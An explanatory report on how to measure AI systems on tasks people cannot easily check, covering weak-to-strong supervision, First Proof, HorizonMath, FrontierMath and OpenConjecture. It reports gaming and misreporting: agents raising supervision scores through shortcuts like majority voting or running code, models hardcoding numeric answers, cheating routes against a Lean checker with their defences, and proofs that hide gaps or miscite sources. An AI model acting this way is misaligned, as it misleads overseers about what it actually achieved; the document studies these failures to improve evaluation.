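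The strong models nearly always outperformed their supervisors, though by very different amounts. On 22 sets of language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when the supervisor was only slightly weaker and almost nothing when it was very weak. When predicting which of several ChatGPT answers people would prefer, they usually recovered only about 10%. This task is an important part of how companies train models to behave as people want.

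Better training methods helped in some cases. One rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the supervisor's. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the typical PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

Burns and colleagues describe two differences between their set-up and people supervising a superhuman model, and both could make the results too optimistic. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so a model trained on human judgements could learn to reproduce human mistakes. The strong models in the experiment had no comparable practice at imitating small models, and the larger ones copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. Second, the strong models had learned from text by people who could already do these tasks. There would be no such examples of a superhuman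 skill, so it might be harder to bring out. In a small test of this concern, an old image classifier supervised newer vision models that had never seen image labels, and the newer models still did significantly better than their supervisor.

Another problem is that researchers use correct answers to develop such methods. Students often did best partway through training, before they had learned too many of the supervisor's errors. On the language tasks, using the correct answers to choose when to stop training raised the PGR by 15 percentage points. Burns and colleagues do not count this as a legitimate method, because nobody supervising a superhuman model would have those answers. But they repeatedly used correct answers to see which methods worked, setting aside only GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until the end.

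Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) took this kind of trial and error much further. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 invented training methods, ran experiments and shared their results, and a server returned the PGR of each idea. The supervisor and student were small, publicly available models. Two human researchers had spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The AI agents reached 0.97 after five more days, which took about 800 hours of combined work and cost $18,000.

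The agents had found their methods using chat tasks, so the researchers tested the two best ones on other tasks. They also used the company's own training system to test the top method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model.

| | Best method | Second-best method |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | PGR of 0.94 | PGR of 0.75 |
| Code | PGR of 0.47 | Made performance worse |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No statistically significant improvement | Not reported |

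Transfer to mathematics was impressive, and even the 0.47 on code was twice what the human researchers had achieved. But a PGR of 0.97 on the original tasks would have been a poor predictor of the result that matters most to anyone training a large model. Anthropic cautions that the trial on Claude Sonnet 4 tested only one idea with a simple scoring method, and that the agents tended to exploit quirks of the models and data they were given.

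Some agents raised their scores without improving supervision. On mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the weak supervisor and told the strong model to choose that answer. On a task about predicting whether code was correct, an agent ran the code to get the answer. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. Choosing the most common answer would be especially risky on tasks nobody can check, because nobody would notice when most of the model's attempts shared the same mistake.

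### Is a question that defeats non-experts hard for everyone?

In the QuALITY experiment, people did badly because they had only five minutes to read a long story. Another half-hour would have made the questions much easier for them but would not have helped the model, which already had the whole text. The time limit made people rely on a model they could not fully check, but their poor results did not show whether the questions were hard for the model.

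GPQA's non-experts lacked knowledge rather than time, which makes them more like someone asking about an open problem. But that knowledge already existed, much of it in the books and papers that models learn from. So a model may do far better on GPQA than on open problems that non-experts get wrong just as often. Reweighting the questions cannot correct for this, because every GPQA question has at least one person who claims to know the answer, and no open problem does.

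Models can also fail at tasks that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt, but on average they succeeded consistently on only 85.8% of the groups of four related prompts. Most of the wrong answers involved visual perception. A person who can't answer a single GPQA question may therefore still be better than these models at some simple visual tasks.

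Expert questions are more useful for testing ways of supervising a model than for estimating its accuracy on open problems. The results of those tests still have to carry over from models that experts can grade to models that they cannot. Cotra argued that if the same methods worked in several fields and for people at several levels of ability, there would be no particular reason for them to fail when a model became slightly better than the best human. That is plausible for a small step, as long as the model does not start deliberately misleading its supervisors. Cotra says this research does not directly address that danger.

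Larger steps are harder to justify because Burns and colleagues found that the trend depended on the task. With the same supervisor, stronger students recovered more of the gap on language tasks but less on chess puzzles. Someone extrapolating beyond human ability would need to know which of these the target task resembles. When predicting human preferences, the students rarely recovered more than a fifth of the gap, even when the supervisor was only a little weaker.

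## First Proof: research problems solved but not yet published

Answers to expert questions are often in the books and papers that models learn from. But most mathematicians have some proofs that nobody else has seen, because months can pass between solving a problem and publishing the solution. First Proof, a project that a group of mathematicians launched in February 2026, uses such problems as proxy tasks. Contributors submit questions from their own research that they have solved but not released. A model has to do real research to answer one of these questions, but the organisers already have a proof and can find specialists to judge the model's proof if it is different.

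*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) published ten questions in its first round, along with an encrypted file of the answers. Anyone could try the questions for about a week before the organisers released the answers on 13 February. The organisers did not call the set a benchmark, because it had too few questions and no grading scheme. A question can have several correct proofs or counterexamples, so an expert has to read every attempt.

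*The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, an essay by the author of one of the questions, reports that two public models solved 2 of the 10 problems in the organisers' own tests. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt estimated that all the models together had solved "maybe eight", while producing thousands of pages of garbage. Nobody had verified how much help people gave the models.

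For the second round, in June, the organisers ran every system themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of four systems that used only publicly available models. Each system had 24 hours to solve ten problems without human input. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were *harnesses*, programs that call AI models many times to plan, draft and check a solution. Teams at ETH Zurich and Aarhus built ProofCouncil, and teams at UCLA and Princeton built the other two. Referees graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. First Proof (2026) announced the results of a third round in October.

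| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof allowed | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Systems | Open to anyone | Four | Five |
| Who ran them | Participants | Organisers | Organisers |
| Grading | Informal online discussion | About 30 referees, one overall rating | 30 referees, separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution |
| Problems solved by at least one system | Perhaps 8 | 7 | 10 |
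| Best system | No ranking | ProofCouncil, 6 | ProofCouncil, 9 |
| Cost of the best system's run | Unknown | $3,186 | $1,888 |
| OpenAI's model without a harness | No official score | 5, for $117 | 7, for $36 |

In June, the referees rated each solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. The first two ratings counted as passes. An error was minor if the referee was sure that a specialist could fix it without the correction needing review. A pass is therefore less useful to non-specialists, who may not be able to fix any remaining errors.

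Spending more did not always help. The UCLA harness, which used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, passed the same five problems as the model alone, at 41 times the cost. In October, the MerLean harness solved four problems, although one of its underlying models, GPT-6 Astra, solved seven without it. The weakest entry, Humanize, used Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download, and solved no problems at a cost of about $2,000.

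The third round also penalised wrong answers. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, with 0 for submitting nothing, and that a solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5. If every submission scored either 1 or −1, a system with probability p of being right would have an expected score of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 from submitting, so it should submit only if p is above one half.

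Siege, Anthropic's entry, submitted solutions to five problems and got three right. MerLean submitted ten and got four right. Someone who couldn't check the proofs and trusted every submission would have been right 60% of the time with Siege and 40% with MerLean.

### How selection affects difficulty

The questions in the February paper by Abouzaid and colleagues had to pass several filters, so a model's score on them does not directly estimate its accuracy on current research questions. It would if they were a sample from the true distribution of questions that mathematicians are working on, as the paper describes them.

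First Proof includes only problems that a mathematician has already solved, whereas an open problem may have no proof that anyone could find with current methods. Four of the ten June problems also stated the result and asked for a proof, so the solver did not have to work out whether it was true. On two of the other six, the Princeton system tried to prove the wrong answer.

The page limit also makes the problems easier. The organisers set it at five pages in February because AI systems at the time were limited. Most of those questions were lemmas, or intermediate results, from larger works whose main theorems the organisers considered out of reach for AI. They later raised the limit to eight and then twelve pages, but a twelve-page proof is still short compared with the solutions to many famous problems.

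Other filters make the problems harder than a typical lemma. In June, the organisers asked for problems that needed a nonstandard insight, and contributors tried them on several public models with a 30-minute limit. The organisers dropped one problem because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and another because a model found a paper from which the answer followed quickly. No model solved any of the ten remaining problems. Gilbert's *First Proof, Second Proof* puts the number of candidates at around 20.

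The February round filtered questions less strictly. The organisers dropped a question if a model found an existing answer they hadn't known about, but they kept at least two that models could solve. The page limit and the grading also changed each time. These differences are reasons not to treat the three rounds as a single series.

To see how much these filters could matter, suppose a system solves 50% of a batch, and pre-testing removed a share f of ordinary research lemmas, all of which the system could have solved. Its accuracy on ordinary lemmas would be f + (1 − f) × 0.5, which is 55% if f is 10% and 70% if f is 40%. For open problems, suppose a share h have a short proof within human reach, and the system solves half of those and none of the rest. Its accuracy would be 0.5h, or 5% if h is 10%. Nobody knows h, and f is hard to estimate from the two dropped problems because contributors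 had probably left out many easy problems before the pre-test. The two effects work in opposite directions, but they are unlikely to cancel out.

Human effort doesn't provide a way to correct for this. The June contributors wrote down in advance how hard their problems had been, and five gave a reasonably clear time.

| Field | Time the contributors needed | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial topology | Three to four hours | 4 of 4 |
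| Computability theory | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| Metric geometry | About two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| Stochastic equations | Four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
| Lattice theory | Four to five months | 2 of 3 |

Systems produced two essentially flawless solutions to the problem that took people longest, but none solved one that took about two weeks of part-time work. Difficulty also varied among people. A referee thought an expert who knew certain papers could have solved the computability problem in a few hours.

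Predictions about AI were no more reliable. The people who contributed a problem about matroids (structures that generalise linear independence) gave a sufficiently advanced system a 60–70% chance of constructing the right object and a 40–50% chance of verifying it correctly, but no system passed.

### Keeping the problems secret

Testing a problem on a commercial model sends the question, though not necessarily the contributor's proof, to the company that runs the model. In February, the organisers turned off the option to share their data for training, but Google still kept the questions for three days and OpenAI for 30. A company that noticed a question could have its own experts work on it, though there is no evidence that this happened.

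In June, contributors could use AI on their problems only through a service that promised not to retain any data. This protected the problems but weakened the filter, because ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was not available through such a service. That model later solved half of the problems that weaker versions had failed. If the organisers had been able to test the problems on it beforehand and had dropped every one it solved, it would probably have scored close to zero, for the same reason that early models scored so badly on Humanity's Last Exam.

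Secrecy also ends when the organisers publish the solutions. Jiang and colleagues ran a new harness called Ansatz on the June problems in September, three months after the solutions had appeared. They counted ten passes: nine complete solutions that an AI verifier accepted and one partial result. They had turned off web search, which stopped the system from looking up the answers, but its underlying models might have learned something from them in training. The RealMath benchmark avoids the need for secrecy by drawing fresh questions from recent papers, but this requires knowing when each model's training ended.

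### What the referees found

Nature described the June round as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data, and formal grading by mathematicians, but the training data could still contain closely related problems. Richard Schwartz, for example, had recently proved a conjecture, open for almost 50 years, about how short a paper Möbius band can be. For First Proof, he restated the question for a different kind of map so that his theorem would not apply directly. A system would have to either find its own proof or recognise that his paper was relevant and adapt its argument.

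Three of the four systems solved the problem by translation. Some reused Schwartz's terminology and even the labels in his paper. Two did not cite the paper, and the third cited it only as background for another part of the proof. The organisers noted that a human author would have been accused of plagiarism. Adapting a difficult proof takes skill, but an open problem may have no similar proof to adapt. Success on this problem is therefore weaker evidence that a system can solve open problems than success on a problem without a similar proof would be.

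Other solutions were more original. On the problem about stochastic equations, which describe systems subject to random noise, ProofCouncil used a different approach from the contributors and proved a stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated the solution essentially flawless. Three systems solved a problem in algebraic combinatorics, each with a formula different from the human one.

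The June report by Abouzaid and colleagues says that solutions tended to handle routine steps in meticulous detail while glossing over the hardest ones. This pattern in the failures matters to anyone who can't check a proof. For example, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to the matroid problem was clear and readable until the most crucial step, where it gave one vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments and cited important works irrelevant to the claim.

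Spot checks are a poor defence against this. If a proof has 30 steps and one of them hides a gap, someone who checks five at random has only a one-in-six chance of looking at the flawed step. Testing a checker on planted errors could also be misleading, because a builder who damages a random step will usually damage a routine one, while the gaps that models leave tend to be in the hardest steps.

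A careful non-expert could catch some of the errors. On the metric geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the result it had to prove, attributed it to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who contributed the problem, and deduced the answer in a few trivial steps. The deduction was valid, so checking the logic would not have exposed the error, but anyone who looked up the cited proposition would have seen that it was not the theorem quoted.

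Looking up the source would have helped less with the problem on stochastic equations. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a result about the equation's long-run behaviour as if it held everywhere. The result holds only *almost everywhere*, which allows exceptions on a set of measure zero, and handling those exceptions was the central difficulty of the problem. The referees rejected the solution. According to the report, the error would be hard for a non-expert to isolate.

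One June problem was partly open. It concerns a weighted sum of random zeros and ones, where the weights add up to one and each variable is one with probability p. The task is to find the values of p for which the sum is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights. The contributors suspected this holds for every p up to 1/3, but could prove it only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They thought proving the whole range might be as hard as proving a conjecture that is almost 40 years old.

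On the June question closest to an open problem, ProofCouncil settled only some values of p, including a family that appeared to be new, and passed with minor revisions. Two of the four systems, the UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, gave confident but invalid proofs for the whole range of p, which nobody had proved. Each proof relied on two lemmas that were not in the papers it cited for them. The referees found a counterexample to one of the UCLA harness's lemmas, and a slightly weaker form of one of ChatGPT's lemmas is an open conjecture.

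Other failures were easier to deal with because the systems disclosed them. ProofCouncil made real progress on the metric geometry problem but stated clearly that it had not proved the main result, so a non-expert who read its solution would lose little besides time.

A model checking its own work may miss the hidden errors. In an experiment by Jiang and colleagues, AI agents reviewed 831 of their own intermediate results and rejected only three. A fresh AI verifier rejected 20 of the 206 accepted results it checked. The researchers did not choose the 206 at random, so the true rejection rate could be higher or lower than 10%, and the verifier can make mistakes too.

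Mohammed Abouzaid, who conceived First Proof, named the difficulty of checking the solutions as one of the main findings of the June round, as quoted in Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*. Citations had improved by October, when referees judged them adequate in seven of ProofCouncil's ten solutions and four of GPT-6 Astra's.

### How precise is a score out of ten?

Even if the ten problems were a random sample of similar ones, luck could account for much of a system's score. Let p now be the share of similar problems that ProofCouncil would solve. The lower end of a 95% confidence interval is the value of p at which a score of 9 or more would have only a 2.5% chance:

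10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.555

The upper end is the value at which a score of 9 or less would have only a 2.5% chance:

1 − p¹⁰ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.997

A score of 9 out of 10 is therefore consistent with a success rate from about 56% to nearly 100%. The same calculation gives 35% to 93% for GPT-6 Astra's 7 and 0% to 31% for the open-weight system's zero. The open-weight system is clearly behind the other two, but ProofCouncil's lead over GPT-6 Astra is less certain. Suppose ProofCouncil solved the same seven problems plus two more. If each of those two had been equally likely to favour either system, both would have favoured ProofCouncil one time in four.

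Improvement between rounds is also hard to measure. OpenAI's model went from 5 problems solved to 7, but a system with the same 60% chance of solving each problem in both rounds would gain at least two about a quarter of the time. ProofCouncil's rise from 6 to 9 is larger, but server errors kept it from submitting anything on one of the June problems, which ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved. First Proof puts ProofCouncil's improvement at two, apparently crediting it with that problem.

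Narrowing the interval to plus or minus five percentage points would take about 140 problems, or 14 batches, if the success rate were 90%. According to the February paper, a typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable questions a year. Each of the last two batches also needed about 30 referees.

A larger sample would still contain only problems that people had already solved. GPT-6 Astra solved 7 of 10 in October, which gives an interval of 35% to 93%. It resolved only 3% of the 68 open problems in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), far below that interval.

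## Open problems with a reliable check

Some open problems can serve as proxy tasks even though nobody knows the answer, because a solution is hard to find but easy to check. Researchers call this property the *generator–verifier gap*. For example, someone looking for two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 could divide it by each prime number in turn and would succeed on the 23rd try. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. For a 600-digit product of two large primes, a laptop can still do the multiplication instantly, but no published method could find the primes within a lifetime on today's computers.

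If a problem has a reliable check, the person who sets it doesn't need to know the answer, so it can be one that nobody has solved. First Proof can't use unsolved problems, because a mathematician has to solve each of its problems first. Using open problems works only if those with an easy check are as hard as those without one.

Factoring is also convenient because a quick test shows whether a number has any factors other than 1 and itself. Most open problems have no such test, so a model may fail to find a solution because none exists.

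### HorizonMath and FrontierMath: Open Problems

*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) introduced HorizonMath, a set of 101 problems that has since grown to 113. Ten have known solutions and are included for comparison. The other 103 were open when the researchers chose them. The table gives an example of each kind.

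| What the model must find | Example | How a program checks it |
|---|---|---|
| An exact formula for a number known only approximately | An integral from physics, about 1.77425 | Compares the formula with the integral to 20 digits |
| An object that beats the published record | Seven rows of six whole numbers, each starting at 0, with no difference between two numbers in a row occurring twice anywhere and no number above 111 | Lists all 105 differences |
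| An object that may not exist | Three 10 × 10 grids of ten symbols, with each symbol once in every row and column, where overlaying any two grids gives all 100 pairs of symbols | Goes through the cells |

GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model, found a formula for the integral:

Γ(1/4)² / (8√π) + Γ(3/4)² / √π

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The formula agrees with the integral to 140 digits, and Wang and colleagues also give a short derivation.

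Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* contains problems contributed by mathematicians, each with its own checking program, or verifier. It started with 14 problems in January 2026 and grew to 50 in July. One problem asked for a table of 668 rows and 668 columns, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A computer can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows in moments. In August, an Anthropic researcher reported that three people and the company's model Claude had found such a table.

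Other problems require a construction that works for every whole number, which no program can test completely. For these, the solver submits an algorithm, and the verifier runs it on numbers for which no construction is known or could feasibly be found by search.

A verifier can't determine who found a solution. The change log of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* describes a problem about polynomials that a team solved with help from AI. One member said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions. Epoch AI first credited the solution to people, then in September introduced the label "human + AI" for results that probably needed both. Such results are hard to count in an estimate of how often a model succeeds alone.

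### What an automatic check costs

Solving most open problems requires proving a general statement rather than finding an object that a program can test. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program could confirm a counterexample of reasonable size, but mathematicians believe there isn't one, so a model's failure to find one would be uninformative.

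In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, which give a rough idea of how much mathematics this format excludes. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that only 78 of the results were counterexamples and that most of the rest proved or disproved a general statement. The excluded problems may also differ in difficulty. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* mentions that AI may be especially good at problems with an automatic check, which is plausible because companies train models on such tasks.

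Numerical agreement is not proof either. The number e^(π√163) is within a trillionth of 262,537,412,640,768,744 but is not a whole number. Such coincidences are rare. If a model tried a million formulas whose values were effectively random, about ten would match the first five digits of the target, but the chance of any matching 20 digits would be about one in 100 trillion. HorizonMath's prompts show at most five digits, to discourage models from fitting a formula to the number.

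A bigger problem is that a model can match all the digits without finding a formula, by having its code calculate the integral numerically or by typing in the decimal value. HorizonMath forbids this and uses a language model as a filter to detect it. The filter flagged 43 of GPT-5.4 Pro's submissions that had the right numerical value. Without it, GPT-5.4 Pro would have scored 51 out of 113 instead of 8. The filter can make mistakes, so the check is partly a matter of judgement, although experts confirmed the six new results that models found.

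Purpose-built verifiers contain errors too. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems, one about surfaces and one about knots, because their verifiers could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. Epoch AI tests verifiers on easier versions of the problems with known solutions, but a solution to the real problem may take a form nobody anticipated.

Some of the problems also have no solution that a verifier could accept, because the object doesn't exist or is too large to check. Epoch AI roughly estimates that this applies to at least 10% of Open Problems and probably less than 40%, or between 5 and 20 of the 50. A system that solved five would then have solved between 11% and 17% of the solvable ones.

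Hindsight can also change which problems stay in the set. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* announced that AI had solved a conjecture by the mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had tried and failed to settle it several times since 2019. Epoch AI later removed the problem because it no longer seemed notable enough. That decision may have been right, but if people reconsider a problem's importance mainly after AI has solved it, the remaining problems will understate AI's ability.

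### FrontierMath Erdős and the proof checker

Checking proofs in Lean avoids most of these difficulties. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, and its kernel, a small program, confirms that every step follows from the axioms. In FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI released in September 2026, a system must prove or disprove each of 68 conjectures in Lean. A false conjecture is no longer an impossible task, because the system can disprove it. The only impossible tasks would be conjectures that can be neither proved nor disproved from Lean's axioms.

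The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues them. Bloom chose the 68 conjectures from 652 problems still open in August 2026, picking those that seemed most difficult and interesting. Each system gets one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access but can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers.

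With that much freedom, a system might try to fool the checker. Adamczewski and Bloom describe how the checking program, called Comparator, prevents this.

| Way to cheat | Defence |
|---|---|
| Alter the local copy of Lean or its library | Comparator runs in a separate environment and receives only the text of the proof |
| Hide commands that run while Lean processes the proof | Comparator processes the proof in a restricted area and reaches its verdict outside it |
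| Prove a similar but easier statement, or redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial | The statement and every definition it depends on must be identical to a trusted copy |
| Add the conclusion as an axiom | Comparator allows only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Switch off the kernel's checks | Comparator puts the whole proof through the kernel again |

The check still relies on the kernel, Comparator, the restricted area, and an accurate translation of each conjecture into Lean. Google DeepMind's library of formal conjectures supplied 50 of the statements. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. A valid proof of a mistranslated statement would pass without settling the intended problem. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI agent resolved nine of 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. Those nine unambiguously settled only four problems,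 because some were variants or parts of a problem and one contained a term with several possible meanings.

A then-unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. It disproved one about infinite networks for $218 and proved one about the prime factors of sums for $247. The other four systems, two earlier OpenAI models and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable, resolved none. If we treat the conjectures as a random sample of similar ones, 2 out of 68 is consistent with a success rate between 0.4% and 10%.

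According to the list that accompanies Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, people or AI systems had solved 17 of its 68 conjectures by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release. Those proofs may enter the training data of later models. The remedy is to exclude any conjecture solved before a model's training cutoff and to compare all models on the rest.

This makes the set harder as it gets smaller. If we leave out all 17, GPT-6 Astra scores zero on the other 51. A later model that solved two of them would score 4%, almost the same as the original 3%, but that would be a much greater achievement.

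### GPT-6 Astra on solved and unsolved problems

The same model does far better on problems that people have already solved. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the model solved 40 of the 41 problems (97.6%) that Epoch AI keeps private in the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems.

| Problems | Had a person solved them? | What the model submits | GPT-6 Astra's score |
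|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4, revised | Yes | A number or other short answer | 40 of 41 |
| First Proof, October | Yes | A written proof | 7 of 10 |
| FrontierMath Erdős | No | A proof in Lean | 2 of 68 |

Being unsolved is only one of several differences between these sets, so we have to consider how much each of the others contributes.

The Tier 4 score would have been impossible on the original version. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known errors in 2% of FrontierMath problems and assumed a 10% error rate to be cautious. The next spring, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the revised version, released in June, corrected 135 problems and removed 12,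 a total of 42% of the original 350.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls these errors "small but critical". They affected 19 of 50 problems in Tier 4. If the answer key was wrong for all 19, a perfect solver would have scored 62%. After the revision, all models scored higher and the rankings stayed similar. Some of the apparent difficulty therefore came from a faulty answer key, as in Humanity's Last Exam.

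OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to part of it, but that access doesn't seem to explain GPT-6 Astra's high score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the company had 28 of the original 48 private problems. The revision removed seven of the 48, so at least 13 of the 20 that OpenAI had never seen remain, and GPT-6 Astra missed at most one of those.

The form of the answer probably matters. FrontierMath uses short answers because they are easy to grade, and *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that this makes its problems differ in kind from other mathematics. A model can sometimes spot a pattern in small cases and get the right number without being able to prove it. First Proof's referees would reject an answer without a proof, which may explain part of the drop from 98% to 70%, although a score on ten problems also depends heavily on luck.

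The much larger drop to 3% has several possible causes. Bloom chose about a tenth of the open problems for their interest and apparent difficulty. AI users had also been working through his website for months, so the problems easiest for AI had already been solved. Bloom estimates that AI had solved three to five problems of this calibre before August. If the set had included them and GPT-6 Astra had solved them all, its score would have been between 7% and 10%. Bloom's selection may have mattered more, but measuring its effect would require testing the model on a random sample of the 652.

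Writing the proof in Lean is a separate burden. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes another Erdős problem, which an OpenAI model had solved in 18 pages. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that was not yet in Lean's library. GPT-6 Astra may have found correct arguments for some conjectures but run out of money before it finished formalising them.

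Formalisation can't be the only explanation, though, because a similar gap appears in HorizonMath, which doesn't require Lean. GPT-5.6 Sol Max solved 7 of the 10 problems with known solutions and 6 of the 103 open ones. Both groups had the same format, rules and kinds of check. The comparison is imperfect because the model may have seen the known solutions in training, and some open problems may have no solution of the required form.

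A smaller budget doesn't explain the gap with First Proof. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems there at a total cost of $36, or $3.60 per problem attempted, and on FrontierMath Erdős it could spend over 80 times as much per conjecture. All 66 of its failed attempts used the full budget, whereas some models in Epoch AI's January tests gave up early when they recognised a problem as open.

More money helped a little. Epoch AI had at first charged GPT-6 Astra at an older model's prices, so the model could actually spend more than $500 per conjecture. With the extra money, it disproved a third conjecture, Erdős's first serious problem, which dates from 1931. The disproof cost $405, so it doesn't count towards the score. Epoch AI's further attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups, brought the total to 5 of 68. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

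The repeated attempts also showed how uneven the difficulty was. GPT-6 Astra resolved one conjecture in all six attempts, another in all four, and three more in only some attempts. All 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures failed. The model could resolve a few conjectures almost every time and had little chance on most of the others, at least with these budgets, so a score of 3% doesn't mean that it had a 3% chance on each one.

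The last possibility is that most of the conjectures have no proof within reach. Every First Proof problem has a human proof of at most 12 pages. Suppose GPT-6 Astra can resolve 70% of the Erdős conjectures that have such a proof and none of the others. Its score of 3% would then imply that only about 4% of the conjectures, or three, have one. But by 29 October, others had solved enough to bring the total resolved to 17. If all 17 had proofs as accessible as those in First Proof, we would expect the model to have resolved about 12 of them in the benchmark run, but it resolved two.

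So including impossible problems doesn't fully explain the gap. The new proofs may be much longer than 12 pages, harder to find or harder to formalise, and the scores can't separate these explanations. An estimate of GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on an open problem of this calibre should start much closer to 3% than to 70%, and should take into account that the 3% includes the work of formalisation.

### Conjectures drawn at random

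Bloom's selection covers famous, difficult problems, but most conjectures are neither. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) introduced OpenConjecture, which collects conjectures from mathematics preprints posted since February 2026. The researchers drew 200 papers at random and one conjecture from each. OpenAI models attempted each conjecture up to three times, ending with GPT-6 Astra Pro, and each new attempt started from the earlier failures.

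The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, covering 62.5% of the conjectures. The typical attempt cost less than $2. A new copy of the model that had produced each answer then reviewed it, and 84% of the answers passed, but no expert checked them.

OpenConjecture therefore has a representative sample but no reliable check. The 62.5% figure counts answers, some of which are probably wrong, including some that passed review by a copy of the same model.

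Some of the answers may also be correct without addressing the intended question. One counterexample was a network with a single point, and another was the trivial group, which has only one element. The mathematicians who wrote those conjectures probably meant to exclude such cases. Of the counterexamples from the first two attempts that passed review, a model classified about 60% as examples a specialist would try first. Lean would not have prevented this, because it checks whether a proof establishes the statement as written, and here that statement was wrong.

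The conjectures are also new, and few people had tried to settle them, whereas mathematicians had worked on most of Bloom's for decades. So even if all 125 answers were right, the gap between 62.5% and 3% would not show that formalisation or budget was holding models back on the Erdős problems.

Experts could estimate the models' accuracy without reading every answer by checking a random 20 of the 125 proposed answers. The 75 unresolved conjectures need no grading, since the models reported failure on them. If 12 of the 20 were right, the share of correct answers among all 125 would probably be between 36% and 81%, and the models would have settled between 23% and 51% of the conjectures. That range is wide, but it would estimate accuracy on a real population of open problems, which the other benchmarks do not do.

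### Successes without a denominator

Much of the evidence about AI and open problems comes from company announcements, which Adamczewski and Bloom call a numerator without a denominator. Even a perfect check on each announced proof doesn't show how often the model fails. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) objects that "successes are announced and failures are not", and that companies often leave out the number of attempts, the cost and the amount of human help.

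Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, noted that OpenAI had spent less than $2,000 on each of the ten results in its August 2026 paper, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, but had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Noam Brown of OpenAI confirmed that there were some, in a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The success rate would be 50% if OpenAI had made 20 attempts, but 1% if it had made 1,000. The ten proofs would be equally impressive at either rate, but someone needs to know the rate to decide whether to trust the model's next answer.

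Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI posed about 4,000 major open problems to its model, so the 372 in the October release are about 9% of the total. The papers in the release fully solve 63% of the 372, or about 6% of the problems posed, and prove special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42% of the 372, or about 4% of the problems posed.

An earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%, according to Leech and colleagues. Unless the model got worse, the drop to 9% must come from harder problems, less computing per problem, or a different way of counting.

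## Results published after a model was trained

A model may fail to settle an open problem because nobody can settle it yet. Researchers can avoid this by asking about results published after the model's training cutoff. The tester can grade the model immediately against the published answer, but the model has to predict it, much as it would have before anyone ran the experiment. First Proof does something similar with unpublished proofs, but it depends on mathematicians holding back their work, whereas new papers appear all the time.

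Forecasters call this *backtesting*. The alternative is to ask about events that haven't happened yet and wait, which would turn the questions into bridging cases. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls that the gold standard, but it can take months or years. A backtest gives an answer immediately, provided the result hasn't reached the model some other way.

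### Predicting the results of experiments

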